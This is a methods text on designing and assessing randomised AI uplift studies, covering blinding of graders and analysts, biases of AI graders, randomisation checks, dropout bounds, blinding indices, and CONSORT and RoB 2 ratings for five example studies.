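Choosing an AI grader from a model family that participants did not use is sensible, but it removes only the grader's preference for its own family. It would also have been difficult in the Active Site trial, where participants could use models from three major companies. A better safeguard is to have people grade a random sample of each group's work. Suppose the AI grader gives the AI group an average of 7.0 and the control group 6.0, while human graders give 6.6 and 6.0. If the human graders are right, 0.4 points of the apparent 1-point benefit are due to error by the AI grader.

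An AI grader's choice can also depend on the order of the answers. Awuni and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. Choosing at random would change the winner only half the time, so this is a systematic bias toward a position. Averaging the two orders cancels the bias, but it turns every reversed pair into a tie and loses any real difference between the two answers.

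### Removing the traces of AI

Before graders see the work, a team can remove some of the clues to which participants had AI. Except for the first and last, the methods below also remove something the study may want to measure. The first removes almost nothing of that kind, and the last doesn't hide anything.

| Method | What it hides | What remains | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping names, dates, file properties and edit history | Direct evidence of the condition | The whole style | Almost nothing |
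| A common template with a word limit | Layout and length | Word choice and phrasing | Any benefit from better organisation or greater detail |
| Extracting facts before scoring | Nearly all of the style | The number and kind of facts | Clarity and the links between ideas |
| Paraphrasing all the work with one model | Differences in word choice | Content and order of ideas | Quality of writing, and perhaps some errors |
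| Automatic tests | Everything about appearance | Whether the work passes | Readability and anything else the tests miss |
| Several graders | Nothing | Any bias the graders share | Nothing |

A template with fixed headings and a limit of, say, 400 words prevents chatbot users from gaining marks merely by writing more. Participants should receive it before they start. If staff shorten the texts afterwards instead, they have to choose what to keep, and the style may already have shown them who used a chatbot. For code, a formatting program can standardise the layout and remove comments, but graders can then no longer judge how well the author explained the code.

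**Extracting facts.** Someone who does not grade reads each text and fills in a checklist, such as whether a plan names the right equipment and puts the steps in a workable order. Graders see only the checklist. The person filling it in may still read a fluent text more generously. Narrow yes-or-no questions limit this, and a second person can independently fill in the checklist for a sample of texts. A checklist can also make an incoherent plan look complete.

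**Paraphrasing.** In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, frequent users could still identify the AI articles after paraphrasing, and their majority vote was right about all 60 articles in that round. An uplift team would instead paraphrase both groups' work, so all the texts would sound like a chatbot and style would no longer separate the groups. This should also make the texts about equally familiar to an AI grader, which might reduce its family preference. However, the paraphrasing model may correct mistakes, and if the control group made more of them, the corrections would hide part of the real benefit of AI. The team can check for this by planting errors in practice texts and counting how many remain after paraphrasing.

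An automatic test that runs a program and checks its output gives the same result whoever wrote the program. The team should write the tests before it sees any submissions, since someone who has read submissions may write tests that suit one group's typical solution. Tests don't measure whether another programmer could understand or safely change the code, so people have to grade that separately if it matters.

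**Several graders.** Two or more graders per text reduce random error and reveal how much the scores depend on who gives them. Teams often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers chose the better of two answers, or a tie, and agreed on 66.5% of 400 pairs. Their kappa was 0.48, meaning they achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond the 35% or so expected by chance. Even trained people often disagree about the quality of text. A high kappa would not rule out bias, because two graders who both give every fluent text an extra point can agree perfectly while both scoring those texts too high.

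The right method depends on whether style is part of the outcome. If a study tests whether AI helps people write clearer letters, removing the style removes much of the effect. If it tests whether a plan would work, style is a distraction, and automatic tests or a checklist are the best choice where the task allows them. Many tasks need one score for the content with the style removed and another for the original text. The team should decide before the study which is the main outcome.

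### Keeping analysts blinded

To blind analysts, someone outside the analysis replaces "AI" and "control" in the data file with arbitrary letters, such as K and T, and keeps the key. The analysts clean the data, decide on exclusions and run the main comparison before they learn which letter stands for which group.

Letters that stand in for group names are easy to decode. In the Active Site trial, the AI group had 77 people and the control group 76, so anyone who knew those numbers could have decoded the letters by counting the rows for each one. Analysts who expect AI to help will also assume that the group with better results had AI access, and they may be right.

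Shuffled labels are safer. Someone outside the analysis team randomly reassigns the group labels among the participants, and the analysts write and test all their code on these false groups. Any difference between the false groups is due to chance, so the analysts cannot learn which analysis choices favour AI. When the code is final, the outsider restores the true labels and runs it once. Shuffling hides faults that affect only one group, such as a broken tablet in the control room, so the outsider should check for those separately.

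Writing the analysis code in advance also makes checking for errors less biased. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites an estimate that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. Researchers are likely to search hard for a bug after a disappointing result, and may not look at all after the result they hoped for. If they check the code on shuffled data, they can't see the real result, so it can't influence how hard they look. If an error turns up after unblinding, the team should correct it and publish both the original and corrected results.

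Even when conditions are coded, a single column of a usage log can reveal which condition every participant was in. In the Active Site trial, monitoring software recorded what participants did on their study devices. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and made fewer web searches than the control group. A team should keep such logs in a separate file and give analysts only the outcomes, the baseline data and the coded condition until the main analysis is final.

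Questions about how people used the AI then have to wait until after unblinding. Hong and colleagues planned most of their subgroup analyses beforehand, but not those on how heavily people used LLMs or YouTube, so their finding of no clear link between heavier LLM use and success in the cell culture task is exploratory. If the team wants to stop secret AI use in the control group, however, someone has to check that group's logs during the study, and this person should do no grading or analysis.

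## Checking and reporting whether the safeguards held

The outsider who holds the key to the conditions can run most checks on the safeguards while the analysts are still blinded. The best check is to rerun the random assignment, if the team saved the program, the seed and the list of participants. Any mismatch between the rerun and the data file means somebody changed an assignment or made a mistake. Statistical checks are weaker because they can reveal only some failures, so passing them does not show that the safeguards worked.

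### Group sizes

Suppose a team tossed a fair coin for each of 1,000 participants, expecting about 500 in each condition, and ended up with 540 in the AI condition and 460 in the control condition. A chi-squared test compares the actual and expected numbers:

(540 − 500)²/500 + (460 − 500)²/500 = 6.4

A fair coin gives a split this uneven only about 1% of the time (p = 0.01), so the team should look for a cause before analysing any results. Participants may have reloaded the page until the chatbot appeared, or the control page may have crashed before the server recorded the assignment. Comparing the numbers by day, browser and recruiter can help locate the fault. The count should include everyone the server assigned, because counting only people who finished the study mixes faulty assignment with dropout.

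The test misses a lot in a small study. A split of 59 to 41 among 100 people gives p = 0.07, but several people could easily have switched groups. The test also cannot detect a recruiter who steers strong applicants into one group and weak ones into the other, because the group sizes stay the same. It applies only when a coin toss assigns each person. If people are assigned from a single list in blocks of four, one group can never lead by more than two people, so a lead of 80 would prove that something had gone wrong.

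### Baseline differences

Many reports test whether the groups differed significantly at baseline. In the Active Site trial, 15 of the 77 people in the AI condition had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with 7 of the 76 in the control condition. Hong and colleagues tested all levels of education together, obtained p = 0.26 and described the groups as well balanced. A chi-squared test of bachelor's degrees alone, which 12 people in the AI condition and 3 in the control condition had, would give p = 0.02.

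Neither p-value is very informative. A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the assignment was random, any difference is due to chance, whatever the p-value. The test is therefore useful only for detecting faulty assignment, which it does badly. A team that compares 20 unrelated characteristics after a fair draw has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. A dishonest draw can also pass the test, as in the earlier example of a researcher who drew 20 times and kept the most favourable result.

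It is more useful to estimate how far an imbalance could shift the result. Graduates made up 19.5% of the AI group and 9.2% of the control group, a difference of about 10 percentage points. If, hypothetically, 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else would pass a task, this imbalance alone would make the AI group's pass rate about two percentage points higher than the control group's (0.10 × 20). A team can correct for this by adjusting for baseline skill, if it chose the adjustment before seeing the results.

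Patterns can reveal more than single differences. In the hernia trial described by Kennedy and colleagues, comparing patients' ages separately for each surgeon showed where the problem was. An uplift team with several recruiters can likewise compare baseline scores separately for each recruiter. The checklist from Hopewell and colleagues includes a table of baseline characteristics by group, but not p-values.

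### Dropout by condition

In the Active Site trial, 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the control group left early or missed too many sessions, but these similar totals do not show that the two groups lost similar people. Two of the 13 in the AI group withdrew within 48 hours without using the chatbots, so bad experiences with the models cannot explain why they left.

A team can calculate how much dropout could matter. Suppose it assigned 100 people to each condition, and 10 in the AI group and 20 in the control group never took the final test. Of those who did, 45 of 90 passed with AI (50%) and 32 of 80 without it (40%). The difference in dropout gives p = 0.05, but the limits on the result are more informative:

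- If all 10 missing AI participants would have passed and all 20 missing control participants would have failed, the pass rates are 55% and 32%, and AI adds 23 percentage points.
- If the missing AI participants would have failed and the missing control participants would have passed, the rates are 45% and 52%, and AI subtracts seven points.

The true effect is almost certainly less extreme than either bound, but the range shows that the 10-point benefit depends on an assumption about people nobody tested. The range is 30 points wide, the sum of the two dropout rates, so persuading half of the missing people to take the test would halve it.

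*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a live dashboard that shows dropout and group sizes by condition, with thresholds set in advance for pausing the study. This helps catch a broken tool early, provided recruiters cannot see the dashboard.

### A test for steering by recruiters

In 1999, Vance Berger and Derek Exner proposed a test for trials in which recruiters might have guessed the next assignment. For each participant, the analyst calculates the chance of being assigned to the AI group, given all the earlier assignments and the block size. In blocks of four, for example, this chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3 once the first participant in the block has been assigned to AI.

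The analyst then compares people in the same condition. A model that works should raise scores throughout the AI group. It gives no reason for people who entered when an AI place was likely to outscore others in the same group. A recruiter who saves strong applicants for expected AI places would cause that pattern in both groups. This invented example shows average scores out of 100, with the number of people in brackets:

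| | Entered when an AI place was likelier | Entered when a control place was likelier | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI condition | 64 (70) | 56 (30) | 61.6 (100) |
| Control condition | 60 (30) | 52 (70) | 54.4 (100) |

The groups differ by 7.2 points overall, but by only four points among people who entered with the same expectation. Those four points are the true effect of the model. The other 3.2 points come from steering, which also causes the eight-point gap within each row.

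Real steering would seldom be this easy to detect. In the earlier example, a recruiter who shifts scores by 0.2 standard deviations and guesses from blocks of four creates a false difference of 0.17 standard deviations. In a study of 200 people, the Berger–Exner test would detect this steering at the usual 0.05 level only about one time in three. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that nobody steered.

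The test also requires the exact order of enrolment and the full sequence, which few reports include. It does not apply to simple randomisation, where the chance is always 1/2, or to a single batch such as Active Site's, where recruiters had no next assignment to guess.

### Guesses about the condition

To check whether blinding worked, a team can ask graders which condition they think each piece of work came from, with "unsure" as an option. Heejung Bang and colleagues published a simple way to score the answers in 2004:

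Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers

The index is 1 if every guess is correct, 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if every guess is wrong. Suppose graders assess 60 works from the AI condition and guess correctly for 39, wrongly for 12, and are unsure about 9. The index is (39 − 12)/60 = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.65 if the guesses are independent.

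A team has to calculate the index separately for each condition, because an index of 0.45 in the AI group doesn't show whether graders can tell the groups apart. If graders also guess correctly for 39 of 60 control works and wrongly for 12, they can often tell. If they instead guess "AI" for 39 control works and "control" for 12, the control index is −0.45. They are calling most of the work in both groups AI-assisted, so any reward or penalty for suspected AI use affects both groups equally.

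An older index from James and colleagues (1996) combines both groups into one figure and counts "unsure" answers as successful blinding. It cannot distinguish graders who call everything AI-assisted from graders who guess at random, so Bang's index is more useful for uplift studies.

The same formula works for participants if a study gives them different models in identical windows. If participants can see whether they have a chatbot, they already know their group, so the team should measure their expectations instead.

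### When correct guesses are not a leak

Graders may guess a participant's group correctly because the AI improved the work. Suppose a team has removed all stylistic clues to group assignment, and graders assume that passing work came from the AI group and failing work from the control group. If 60% of the AI group and 40% of the control group pass, the graders guess correctly for 60% of the works in each group and incorrectly for 40%. Bang's index, the difference between those two percentages, is then 0.20 in both groups, even though only the quality of the work hinted at who had used the AI.

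The size of the effect limits how far this explanation can go. If the quality of the work follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and the AI group is better by d standard deviations, guessing from quality alone can achieve at most this average index across the two groups:

2Φ(d/2) − 1

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. An improvement of half a standard deviation allows an average index of up to 0.20. For quality alone to explain an index of 0.45 in both groups, the AI group's work would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations better. If an automatic test finds a much smaller difference in quality, graders are probably using other clues. Scores from the same graders can't be used for this comparison because bias may have inflated them.

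Asking graders to explain their guesses also helps. "The plan would work" suggests that they noticed quality, while "it has the usual chatbot headings" suggests that the formatting revealed the condition. Asking graders to guess before scoring makes them think about the condition while they score, but if they guess afterwards, a high score may influence the guess. Asking people who do no grading avoids both problems, but they may be better or worse than the graders at spotting AI text. When participants use one of two models without being told which, asking them early, such as after the first task, leaves less time for the model's usefulness to reveal which one they have.

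Even a high index does not show that recognition changed the scores. The team can test this by having other people grade a sample that has been paraphrased or reduced to extracted facts. If the difference between the groups hardly changes, recognition probably did little harm. The CONSORT checklist includes an item on how investigators achieved blinding, but none on testing it with guesses.

### What the report must state

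The CONSORT items on randomisation and blinding apply almost unchanged to uplift studies. The last column below gives the answers for an invented study that enrolled 200 people one at a time.

| CONSORT 2025 item | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 17a | Who generated the sequence, and how | A statistician from another department, using a published program |
| 17b | The type of randomisation and any restriction | A big stick procedure with a limit of four, without stratification |
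| 18 | How the team concealed and released the sequence | The server released each assignment after locking the consent form and baseline test |
| 19 | Whether people who enrolled or assigned participants had access to the sequence | Recruiters had no access. One engineer did, and made two logged changes |
| 20a | Who was blinded after assignment | Graders and analysts, but not participants or support staff |
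| 20b | How the team achieved blinding, and how similar the conditions looked | An assistant removed names and file data and shuffled the texts. The control screen had a notepad instead of a chat box |
| 22a and 22b | The numbers assigned, treated and analysed in each group, and reasons for losses | 101 assigned to AI and 99 to control. Six and nine left, mostly for lack of time |
| 25 | Baseline characteristics of each group | Test scores, education and previous use of AI |

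Item 10 covers important changes after the study began. Hong and colleagues report several and date them, so a reader can judge whether results influenced them. On the second day, they added an easier standard for moving on from the first task because few participants were passing it. They also lowered a required yield in another task before anyone had submitted a sample. Neither change could have been a response to results on the tasks that made up the main outcome, because there were none yet.

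Hróbjartsson and colleagues list matching items for the protocol, which a team writes before the study. They ask the team to put the block size and similar restrictions in a separate document that recruiters cannot open. The protocol should also state when and how someone may reveal a blinded assignment during the trial. In a laboratory study, for example, a safety officer investigating an accident may need to read a participant's conversations with the model.

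*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds requirements specific to AI:

- **Guideline 12** asks teams to measure AI literacy and expertise before randomising, and to use blocks within groups of similar people if the study has fewer than 500 participants. The report should give the software, the seed, the assignment ratio, the timing relative to enrolment, who did the draw and how the team concealed it.
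- **Guideline 14**, which recommends the matching layouts described earlier, also asks for equal access to information and similar mental effort in both conditions. The team should test both interfaces before the study.
- **Guideline 16** asks for the blinding status of participants, administrators, graders and analysts. Graders should have no other role in the study and should see the work in random order without identifying data. The guideline suggests a minimum intraclass correlation such as 0.70, which means that about 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the works. It also asks teams to check whether graders become stricter or more lenient over time.

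The blocks in Guideline 12 suit batch randomisation better than rolling enrolment. The team should not publish the seed until enrolment and grading are finished. Guideline 14 goes too far if it requires equal access to information, because better access to information is much of what a chatbot provides. Publishing screenshots of both interfaces would let readers judge which differences belong to the treatment. The guidelines are a proposal, and their authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

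The same framework ranks transparency in levels, which apply well to concealment. Disclosure means stating that the team concealed the assignments, sharing means publishing the randomisation program and the log, and verification means that an independent person repeats the draw and confirms the assignments. The Active Site team published its randomisation program and analysis code, so its report goes beyond disclosure.

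AI companies usually publish the results of safety tests in model reports, also called system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological dangers. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmarks, which test a model without human participants, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that reports describe:

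- how the team recruited participants, and their education, background in the field and experience with AI;
- what AI training they received, which models they used and whether safeguards were active;
- how the team prevented and monitored rule-breaking and contamination, and any notable cases;
- what size of effect the study could detect.

The appendix refers readers to CONSORT and SPIRIT for concealment and blinding and gives no advice of its own. This is a serious gap for anyone who uses the appendix as a complete checklist. The standard's benchmark template does include a line on whether human grading was blinded, and uplift reports should copy that line.

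McCaslin and colleagues allow companies to withhold dangerous details if an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, sees them and confirms in the report that it has done so. This exception seldom justifies omitting the safeguards, because knowing who generated the group assignments does not help anyone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues mention Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which described a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning biological weapons, and warn that such a trial is less useful if outsiders cannot examine its methods.

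### How RoB 2 would judge an unblinded study

Complete reporting does not make a study sound. Hopewell and colleagues stress that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality, and a team could satisfy every item while reporting that it did not conceal allocation. Medical reviewers judge bias with RoB 2, a tool published in 2019 and recommended for Cochrane reviews. A reviewer answers set questions in five areas and rates each area as "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst area's rating, and concerns in several areas can add up to high risk.

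RoB 2 rates each result separately, because one study may measure some outcomes well and others badly. The table shows ratings for two results from a hypothetical uplift study with concealed assignment and unblinded participants.

| Area | Score on an automatic test | Participants' ratings of their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Low: random and concealed | Low: random and concealed |
| Departures from the assigned conditions | Low if there were none, some concerns if a few control participants used AI with little effect | The same |
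| Missing outcomes | Low if nearly everyone took the test | Low if nearly everyone answered |
| Measurement of the outcome | Low: knowledge of the condition cannot affect the scoring | High: participants know their condition, and it probably affects their ratings |
| Selection of the reported result | Low if the analysis followed a plan made before unblinding | The same |
| **Overall** | **Low or some concerns** | **High** |

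RoB 2 therefore does not automatically penalise a study for unblinded participants. To assess the effect of assignment, a reviewer judges whether the experiment caused people to depart from their conditions, whether the departures probably affected the outcome and whether they were balanced between the groups. Contamination by disappointed control participants clearly counts as a departure. Reduced effort is harder to classify, because a discouraged person may follow every rule. A reviewer should still consider it under departures, because otherwise the assessment could miss a major risk in long uplift studies.

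Hong and colleagues point out that early uplift studies in biology, including OpenAI's in 2024, mostly tested written planning and information retrieval. Someone has to grade such work, and RoB 2 normally rates the measurement as at low risk of bias if the graders did not know the condition. But if Bang's index shows that they recognised most of the AI-assisted work, calling them blinded would be misleading, and the rating should be worse.

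Ratings can differ within one study, as in the Active Site trial. Its main result probably deserves "some concerns" because the control group was slightly contaminated. The cell culture result that excluded people with poor attendance deserves "high risk" as an estimate of the effect of assignment, because it dropped 16% of participants after randomisation. Its p-value of 0.025 also comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05.

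### Five studies compared

In all five studies below, participants knew when they had AI. The ratings are informal and refer to each study's main comparison. A formal assessment would have at least two reviewers working independently.

| Study | Assignment | Concealment | Outcome and blinding | Likely RoB 2 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, 153 novices in a laboratory | An independent statistician drew one batch | Enrolment had closed, and staff could not see the table | Mostly instrument readings, with blinded assessors and analysts | Some concerns: slight contamination |
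| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 10 novices in a laboratory | Random, but method not reported | Not reported | Instrument check of the final product, blinding not reported | High: unknown concealment, help from experts and no reported analysis plan |
| Becker and colleagues, 246 programming tasks | Simulated coin toss for each task | Developers listed tasks and made forecasts first | Completion time, without graders | Some concerns: developers dropped 24 tasks and left 13 unfinished |
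| METR's late-2025 study, more than 800 programming tasks | Random for each task | Developers described each task first | Times reported by developers who knew the condition | High: some developers finished fewer no-AI tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, the 10 people who switched conditions | Alternating, not random | None, since the next condition was predictable | Accuracy on biology questions | High: predictable assignment |

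A team may have used a safeguard that a reviewer marks as "not reported". Romero-Severson and colleagues may have drawn names from a hat in front of witnesses, but a reviewer using RoB 2 can only give credit for what they can find out. The pilot also shows why a report should define success in advance. Its methods section defines success as the instrument detecting the intended product, but the team compared how many people completed the procedure, which was four with ChatGPT and three without it. The instrument detected the product for only three of those four and two of those three. The difference between the groups is one person under both definitions, but in a study of 10 people, a different definition could easily have removed or doubled it.

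A rating also does not show how large a bias was or how precise a result is. The alternating comparison by Zhang and colleagues gets the worst rating for randomisation, although predictable assignment probably cannot explain its fourfold gain. The Active Site trial gets a better rating despite its very imprecise main result.

RoB 2 also doesn't cover the tasks that METR's developers held back before assignment. A reviewer has to assess that problem separately, using the team's account of which people and tasks never entered the study.
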